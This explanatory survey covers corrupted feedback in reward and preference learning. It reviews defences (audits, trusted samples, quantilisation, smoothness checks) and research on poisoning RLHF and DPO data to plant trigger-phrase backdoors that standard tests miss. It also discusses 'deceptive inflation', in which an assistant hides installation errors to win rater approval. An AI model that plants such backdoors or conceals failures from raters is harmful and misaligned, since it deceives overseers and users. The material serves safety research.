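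The same thing happens with A and B, again by inference from the numerical case. With n verified labels, following the majority has an expected regret of about 0.34/√n per reply at the gap that makes this regret largest. For 100 labels, the regret is 0.034 and the gap is about 0.15. This intermediate gap is the worst case because larger gaps are easier to detect and wrong choices at smaller gaps cause less regret. Without any usable labels, the worst-case regret is 0.5 when the gap can be as large as 1, so 100 verified labels remove more than 90% of it.

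If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total on the hardest problem is at least of order T^(2/3). T/√B and B are equal at this order, which means about 10,000 checks in a million rounds.

Rangi and colleagues also combine a limit on checks with a limit C on the total corruption. A weak attacker can then add at most the smaller of C and T/√B to the regret, ignoring K and logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so checking improves the bound only if the attacker can corrupt more than about 10,000 rewards. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for strong attackers, but the learner has to know C.

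They leave open what happens if a check shows only whether a reward is corrupt and not what it should have been. This distinction doesn't matter for preference labels, because a label has only two possible values, so a learner that knows a label was changed also knows the original.

### What checks reveal about the other labels

A learner that ignores unchecked labels wastes most of its data. It could instead use the checked labels to judge how far to trust the rest. Suppose the learner verifies 299 labels chosen at random from a large dataset that the attacker can no longer change. If none of them was flipped, the learner can be 95% confident that the corruption share η is below 1%. Defences for fixed datasets need this kind of limit.

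This works only if the attacker can't tell which labels the learner will check. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies several learners that share a budget of checks, and it lets the attacker see before acting whether a round will be checked. Such an attacker would flip only unchecked labels, so a random audit would find nothing.

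Random checks can also miss a concentrated attack. In the dataset with 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern sources, flipping 46 labels was enough to reverse what the learner inferred about sources. An audit of 299 random labels finds none of those flips about a quarter of the time. Verifying the 100 comparisons about sources would work far better, but that requires knowing that they matter. The attacker can also corrupt the verification itself, by bribing the expert or altering the record after the check.

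Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that audits play the same role when a program accepts or rejects a model's answers during training. They assume that the program accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. As with reversed preference labels, the training record alone cannot show whether any accepted answers are wrong, and no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is correct, which rules out every account of correctness that disagrees with the result. In their language-model experiment, the program's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some answers reversed the trend.

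A few clean labels can also help a learner correct for errors in the others, if it knows something about how they were corrupted. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback such as likes and dislikes on single answers. It assumes that a "like" for answer x turns into a "dislike" with probability μ(x), and a "dislike" into a "like" with probability ν(x). A learner generally can't work out these rates from the noisy feedback alone. The method estimates them by matching answers with similar content and adjusting the noisy data until it resembles the clean sample. It then uses the estimates to correct the training loss. If they are right and μ(x) + ν(x) is below 1 for every answer, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average.

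Flipping every label violates this condition. So does replacing every label with a coin toss, which also defeats the earlier correction for random flips. A subtler attacker could flip labels only on kinds of answers missing from the clean sample, where the method has to guess the rates from similar answers.

### A trusted sample beside a mostly corrupt dataset

Charikar and colleagues study a related problem with fixed datasets. In their *semi-verified* model, the learner has k verified points and a main dataset. A fraction α of the main dataset is genuine, but the learner doesn't know which points those are, and an attacker may have written the rest. Charikar and colleagues say that the untrusted data can't help if nothing is known about it. Their model therefore changes two premises by giving the learner some data the attacker can't alter and limiting the attacker to at most 1 − α of the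 main dataset.

The method first uses the untrusted data to draw up a short list of candidate answers. Fake points that resemble the genuine ones can do little harm, and those that look very different form separate clusters. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, at most about 1/α clusters can be as large as the genuine one, so the list needs only about that many candidates. The method then uses the verified points to choose from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only triples the number needed.

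The saving is large when there is a lot to learn. Suppose the learner wants the average of points that each consist of d numbers, with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. The average of k verified points typically misses by about σ√(d/k). The list contains a candidate whose error, up to a constant, is at most

σ√(log(2/α)/α),

which doesn't depend on d. With 10,000 numbers and a tenth of the data genuine, this is about 5.5σ. Leaving out constants, the learner would need about 330 verified points to do as well without the untrusted data, but far fewer to choose from a list of ten.

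The list would contain both answers A and B, so choosing between them would take as many verified labels as it would without the dataset. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so a learner that uses its verified points to pick one is also limited to that candidate's accuracy.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) contains the result closest to human labelling. In its basic model, n raters score n items, and a share α of the raters are reliable, meaning that they agree with the manager on average. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to find the best share β of the items and can rate a few personally. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager must rate some items, because the unreliable raters can behave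 just like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled.

The algorithm looks for large groups of raters who agree on which items are best, and uses the manager's ratings to pick the right group. With 99% probability it finds a set of items whose average quality is within ε of the best, if each rater scores on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager scores on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number grows with n, but both can be large. If a fifth of the raters are reliable (α = 0.2), the manager wants the top tenth of the items (β = 0.1), and ε is 0.1, the manager has to rate about 6,200 items and each rater 12.5 million, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably not the best possible, but it would have to be far smaller for the guarantee to be usable in practice.

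The manager in this model rates items *after* the raters have finished. Test questions with known answers are weaker protection, because colluding raters can recognise them and answer only those honestly. Even with random checks made afterwards, the attacker's raters can copy the honest ones on almost everything and lie about the few items the attacker cares about. The guarantee concerns average quality, so it doesn't rule this out. On an open platform, the attacker could also register enough accounts to push the share of reliable raters below α.

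### Safe places and majority votes

A learner may know where corruption can occur even if it knows nothing about how many labels are false. In that case, the premise that the learner knows nothing about how the attacker changed the data does not hold.

For numerical rewards, Everitt and colleagues found that two corrupt states could make even a careful learner fail, because it observed each state's reward only while in that state. Their remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets a learner in one state receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot whose sensor fails in the shower could go to the kitchen and ask someone whether it should be in the shower.

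Corruption now depends on where the learner is when it receives the information. In a safe state, every report is true. At most q of the other states are corrupt, and reports received there may be false. Theorem 19 says that the learner can find the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can receive reports

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states.

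The theorem also requires that the learner can reach any state from any other. The careful Bayesian learner's average regret then tends to zero (Theorem 20).

The 2q comes from the possibility of a tie. Suppose at most one room is corrupt. In the kitchen and the hall, the robot observes that standing in the shower is worth 0, but in the shower it observes 1. The true value must be 0, because if it were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt. If the robot had observations from only the kitchen and the shower, it couldn't tell which was wrong. Similarly, two corrupt rooms can produce a tie among observations from four rooms, but not from five.

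By inference, the same idea applies to preference labels, where it can withstand more flips than the per-pair threshold allows. Suppose three companies each collect 100 labels on A against B, the gap is 1, and an attacker controls one company. That company reports all 100 labels for B. The other two report about 73 each for A, so A has about 146 of the 300 labels, and a learner that pools them will usually choose B. A learner that counts each company's majority as one vote chooses A by two to one, and the chance that either honest company has the wrong majority is about one in a million. The attacker changed about 24% of all the labels, slightly more than the 23.1% that can hide a gap of 1 when an attacker can flip labels anywhere, but here it could flip only one company's labels.

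This protection disappears if the companies share something the attacker can exploit, such as a pool of workers or labelling software. The general impossibility result also applies to decoupled feedback, because a learner can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues assume that the learner always identifies its current state correctly, but an attacker might cause it to mistake an unsafe state for a safe one. They also assume that the corruption doesn't change over time, and they list both issues as open problems.

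Cross-checking also does not help with mistakes that people share. The majority vote assumes that all uncorrupted reports agree with the true reward. Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality and misjudgement probably need different assumptions.

They think that stories about human values, and evaluations by a supervisor in a safe laboratory, could realistically meet the theorem's conditions. They are less confident about watching a person act, because a person's choices mostly reveal the value of states that can be reached soon, and each state may get evidence from too few places. The "finite time" in the theorem may also be very long. In their proof, the learner moves at random, and with 25 states, five actions and journeys of eight steps, the upper bound on the expected time is nearly 10^17 steps.

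### Choosing at random among high-scoring options

When a learner can't cross-check, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, which they take from Jessica Taylor. The learner picks at random from all options whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, rather than picking the one with the highest. It never finds out which rewards are false. This approach relies on rejecting a different premise of the impossibility result, that no single policy is good under every reward people might have. If good options are common and corrupt ones are rare, a random choice among high scorers does fairly well in every possible world.

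Suppose there are N states, at most q of them corrupt, and the learner can stay in whichever it likes. For any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. At most q of the high-scoring states are false, so the expected true reward is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

| Corrupt share of states | Limit on regret per step |
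|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 2% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 33% | 0.82 |

In the earlier case with 100 risky states and two corrupt ones, a learner that settled on the best-looking state could lose 0.99 per step. Quantilisation limits the loss to 0.26. With six states and two corrupt ones, it barely helps, since the limit is 0.82 and the careful learner lost 0.83.

Randomness helps the learner because the attacker has to choose which states to corrupt without knowing which one the learner will draw. The learner has to randomise over the states that provide the reward rather than over actions, because if many actions lead to the same corrupt state, picking actions at random will usually lead there.

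Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles, worth 0.9 each, quantilising learners earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on δ. Q-learning, a standard method, earned 0.009 because it settled on the corrupt tile. With only one good tile, a learner using the threshold given by the formula (δ = 0.8) earned 0.05. The theorem requires good options to be common, but most of the other tiles were worth 0.1. The results also varied widely between runs, as expected when so much depends on a single draw.

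Preference learning may break the assumption that corrupt options are rare, because a few flips can affect the scores of every answer. An attacker who can reverse how one widely shared feature affects scores doesn't have to corrupt options one by one. After the 46 flips in the example about sources, *all* the highest-scoring answers leave sources out, so picking among them at random doesn't help.

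### Corruption that shows up as a jump

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that false rewards stand out from their surroundings. Given a measure of distance between states, they assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that every corrupt state violates this limit by more than any uncorrupted state appears to. Like a limit on where corruption occurs, this gives the learner information about how the data went wrong.

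Five states lie in a row, one step apart, with true rewards of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, but the second state's observed reward is 11. Two states conflict if their rewards differ by more than the number of steps between them. The only conflicts here are between the second state and the first, which differ by 5, and between the second and the third, which differ by 3. The algorithm repeatedly removes the state with the most conflicts until none remain, so here it removes only the second. It then gives that state the lowest reward its neighbours allow. The third state has a reward of 8 and is one step away, so the second gets 7, which happens to be its true reward.

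Mancuso and colleagues prove that this method finds every corrupt state when the assumptions hold. If some optimal policy also avoids the corrupt states, a learner that uses the replacement rewards will find an optimal policy. In two small grid simulations, an ordinary learner pursued the false rewards and earned 48 points of true reward. Their learner earned 64, the same as one that saw the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes.

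An attacker can defeat the assumption with false rewards that also change smoothly. If it reverses the whole row, so that the states show 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, neighbours still differ by exactly 1 and the algorithm detects nothing wrong. Reversal works for every reward function, because −r changes exactly as fast as r. Replacing the labels with coin tosses makes the rewards look even smoother, because every answer then appears to have the same reward.

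True rewards can also differ sharply between similar answers. Two medical answers may differ by only one digit in a dose, yet one may be dangerous. A method that measures distance by wording would classify the dangerous answer's true reward as corrupt. Someone has to supply a distance that reflects what people care about and is on the same scale as the reward. Mancuso and colleagues leave learning such a distance from data to future work.

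Smoothness becomes much more useful when the learner can also check a few rewards. Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking a supervisor about whichever state would most reduce the limit on regret. In the reversed row, checking the two ends would reveal true rewards of 6 and 10. The reward can rise by at most 1 per step and must rise by 4 over four steps, so the three states in between must be worth 7, 8 and 9, whatever rewards the attacker makes the learner see there.

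## Whether real feedback systems keep corruption within limits

Every guarantee that assumes a limit on flipped labels needs a number for that limit. A learner can't infer the number from the labels on a pair, so it has to come from knowledge of how the developer collects and stores feedback.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) justify their limit by arguing that an attacker can obtain only so many labels, because fake accounts and bribes cost money and malware reaches only some users' devices. This is a good reason to expect some limit, but it doesn't show how large the limit is, which depends on where the corruption comes from.

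### Paid annotators

A numerical limit on corruption is easiest to justify when a developer hires the labellers and knows who they are. If 200 people share the work equally, one dishonest person supplies 0.5% of the labels, and ten who collude supply 5%.

Even 0.5% of the labels takes little effort to produce. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used a public Anthropic dataset in which 0.5% is 212 comparisons, or about seven hours' work at two minutes each. They don't estimate what share one person would control in practice, but they say it is reasonable to assume that an attacker could control some fraction, because developers need so many labels and find them hard to check.

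The number of honest labellers gives no useful limit on corruption if one contractor supplies all the labels, because whoever controls that contractor's labelling software can change every label.

Who decides what each person labels also matters. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote each request and judged the two answers to it, so a dishonest annotator could devote all their labels to one subject. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people.

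A correct count of one person's labels can still understate their influence. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that different sets of flips can lead a model to learn the same reward, so an attacker can look for the smallest set. This reduces the number of flips most when the reward depends on few features compared with the number of comparisons.

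### What a small share of labels can do

Rando and Tramèr tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a secret phrase. On requests with the phrase, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and to about 30% with 4% poisoned. The language model trained on the reward model's scores was harder to corrupt. The backdoor usually survived this training only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, which Rando and Tramèr say might be impractical. Poisoning 3% was enough when training lasted longer or the attack concerned a single topic.

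DPO proved easier to attack. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.42 when the attacker poisoned a carefully chosen 0.5% of the data, and 3.43 when it poisoned a random 4%. Choosing carefully required a model trained on the clean dataset, which a hired annotator is unlikely to have. Causing harm without a secret phrase took far more poisoned labels. Poisoning a carefully chosen 25% had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%.

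Other papers tested attacks with less obviously dangerous aims. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tried to make answers longer, which costs money when users pay by length. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a named company or group. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models, partly by trying to make them mention a chosen name or topic after a trigger phrase.

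| Experiment | Share of data | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% flipped | Answers longer than the clean model's on 73% of requests, compared with 57% for less selective flips |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% flipped | Nearly 100% success in a language-model safety task; many other tasks needed 1–10% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–5% added | Reward model favoured the attacker's replies over people's preferred ones 80–95% of the time, up from averages of 22% and 65% on the two datasets |
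| Fu and colleagues | 3% altered | Target mentioned more often, by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points depending on the model |

Standard tests would have missed most of this damage. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models were still about 72% accurate on ordinary comparisons, the same as the clean models. Rando and Tramèr's reward models also kept their accuracy on requests without the phrase.

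PoisonBench results make it hard to name a safe share of poisoned data. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average effect was 16 percentage points for the model with three billion parameters, 78 for the one with 14 billion and 54 for the one with 32 billion. A developer who finds that one model withstands 3% poisoning cannot assume that another will.

A model can learn a poisoned preference without often acting on it. The more recent *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used for DPO. Both models tested came to favour the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attack had only limited success on new requests. One possible explanation is that DPO trains a model on the relative probability of two replies, so one reply can become more probable than the other and still be too improbable for the model to produce often.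 The models' helpfulness scores improved despite the poisoning, in one case by 18.3 percentage points.

All these experiments simulated the attacker. They measure what a given share can do, not how often anyone obtains that share.

### Why the theorems and experiments are hard to compare

The experiments corrupted between 0.3% and 10% of the data, apart from the much larger shares needed to cause harm without a trigger. For a single pair with a reward gap of 1, the majority label stays correct until the attacker can flip 23.1% of the labels. The theorem for R-P2R, the defence based on repeated comparisons, covers only about six flips in ten million with the settings of its grid simulation. An attack on 0.5% of the data should therefore fail by the majority threshold, but it is thousands of times too large for the R-P2R guarantee.

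The 23.1% threshold does not protect against a backdoor, because it applies to the labels on a single question. Honest labellers don't use the secret phrase, so even an attacker who supplies 0.5% of the dataset supplies all the labels that show what to do when the phrase appears. Corruption on that question is effectively unbounded, and honest labels on other subjects don't offset it.

Guarantees for whole datasets don't rule out a backdoor either. Some require uniform coverage and don't apply, because the clean data contain no examples with the trigger phrase. Others limit the average loss over ordinary requests, which almost never contain the phrase, so a policy can meet the limit and still behave as badly as possible whenever someone types it.

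The experiments also did not measure regret. A model that mentions a car company more often may lose very little true reward, while a single dangerous answer may lose a lot. Some attackers wrote new answers or altered requests, which theorems about flipped labels do not cover. Many of the theorems also assume rewards or policies with a simple linear form. Yang, Xu and Lai report only preliminary tests on small policies without that form.

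If an attack succeeds by changing 0.5% of the labels, no useful guarantee can cover that attack at that share. An attack that fails at 4% shows much less, because a better attacker might succeed.

### Labellers who want a different result

A labeller can distort the result without wanting to cause harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each have their own reward and may misreport it to pull the policy towards what they like. The true reward here is the average of all k labellers' rewards, which may conflict, and the aim is to find the policy that maximises this average.

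With one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeller can provably make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference. In the worst case, the learned policy earns almost no reward while the best policy earns almost the maximum.

A simple average shows why overstating works. Suppose a method fits a separate reward for each of 100 labellers and averages them. Ninety-nine people give some feature a weight of 0.1, and one person labels as if the weight were −20. The average is about −0.1, so one person who supplied 1% of the labels makes the policy avoid a feature that the other 99 like. If everyone had labelled the same pair and the developer had pooled the labels, that person could have moved the result by at most one percentage point. A limit on the share of false labels is therefore useful only if the learning method also limits how much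 each person's labels can change the result.

One remedy is a *strategyproof* method, under which no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which, roughly, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

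Suppose there are 100 labellers, and answer A is worth 1 to the first and 0 to everyone else, while answer B is worth 0.99 to the first and 1 to everyone else. A rule that always follows the first labeller chooses A, which has an average reward of 0.01, although B's average is almost 1. A rule that always chooses between the same two answers does badly when both are nearly worthless and a third is good. Collecting more labels doesn't improve the result in either case.

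Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It takes the median of the labellers' fitted weights, which stays at 0.1 in the earlier example no matter how extreme the last person's labels are. Under extra assumptions about which policies are possible and how well each person's data cover them, labellers gain less from lying as the number of labels grows. The policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and labels grow.

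The method may need an enormous amount of data, though. One term in its error bound is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d the number of features and n the number of labels per person. With 100 labellers and ten features, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about ten million labels from each person, ignoring other factors. The bound may be pessimistic, but it gives little assurance of accuracy with the number of labels a developer could realistically collect.

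### Public ratings and false accounts

When anyone can rate answers, a limit on the number of dishonest people does not limit the number of dishonest labels, because one person can open many accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. If 10,000 honest users each submit one rating, an attacker who submits one from each of 2,500 accounts supplies 20% of the total, and an attacker with 10,000 accounts supplies half.

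False accounts add labels instead of flipping them, so the attacker needs more of them. If 73 of 100 honest labels favour A, an attacker can create a tie by flipping 23 labels or by adding 46 labels for B. The larger number hinders the attacker only if accounts are expensive. The number of false accounts is limited to roughly the attacker's budget divided by the price of an account. Identity checks can raise the price, but the developer still has to guess the budget.

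In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could affect an open model with seven billion parameters. Most of their tests used KTO, a method that learns from approval or disapproval of single answers. When 10% of 2,000 training examples were poisoned, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51–65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

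The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, compared with 34% with no poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean feedback did little to counter the attack because it covered other subjects. As with the backdoor, the attacker supplied about 1% of all ratings but nearly all the ratings on the targeted subject. A popular service with millions of ratings may therefore be no safer than a small one on subjects that few honest users rate.

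The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the false news, smaller attacks had no visible effect on open-ended answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to encourage, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions when 10% of the data was poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already knows how to do is easier than making it contradict what it knows.

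The paper also describes the results under DPO as comparable, but its figures suggest otherwise. For the invented animal, it reports an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. The experiments show that public ratings can change what a model treats as true, but the size of the change depends heavily on the training method and on how researchers measure it.

### Access to stored labels

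An attacker who can edit the database of labels is the closest practical match to unbounded corruption. They don't need false accounts or dishonest annotators. They can read every genuine label before deciding what to change, and changing all of them may be no harder than changing one.

A guarantee can't depend on an intruder changing only a few labels, though an intruder might do so to avoid notice. Asking labellers to confirm their recorded choices wouldn't help much if they noticed changes as rarely as the workers in *Aligning to Illusions* did. A separate record that the intruder can't reach would be more useful, because the developer could check the stored labels against it.

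Public datasets carry a similar risk, even without a break-in. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that developers commonly train on preference data they find online because collecting their own is expensive. Whoever publishes such a dataset can choose every label in it. The number of people who supposedly wrote the labels doesn't show how many the publisher changed.

### Raters misled by the model

The trained model can also corrupt its own feedback, even if every label is genuine. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a model did. In one example, an assistant tries to install software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees a clean log can't tell whether the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure.

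Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failure that the assistant reports is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −0.5, because the user will discover it later. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. To that rater, the clean log is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers a hidden failure to a reported one with probability σ(0.7), or 67%. If the rater could see everything, the probability would be σ(−0.5), or 38%. Partial information has the same average effect as flipping 29% of the labels in favour of hiding the failure, more than twice the 12.2% needed to conceal a gap of 0.5. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all see the same log and draw the same conclusion. Verifying the labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they are all genuine.

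Lang and colleagues prove that when standard RLHF learns a suboptimal policy from such feedback, the policy has at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the model makes its work look better than it is, as the assistant does by hiding errors. In *overjustification*, it gives up some true reward to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail to reassure a suspicious rater. The result assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

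A learner that knows exactly what raters believe can correct some of these errors. In small experiments, taking the raters' limited view into account improved the learned policy. But the labels may still fit very different rewards. In the installation example, the learner can infer only that a clean log is worth 0.7 on average. That would also be true if a success were worth 0.5 and a hidden failure 1.5, in which case the assistant *should* hide its failures. The learner can't rule this out from the labels, though it defies common sense. Lang and colleagues show that in some problems this ambiguity allows arbitrarily high regret, while in others the feedback determines the reward of every course of action up to a constant.

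The learner also needs information about the raters' beliefs beyond the labels themselves. A rater who was 90% sure that a clean log meant success, and who valued a hidden failure at −2, would give the same labels as the rater in the example.
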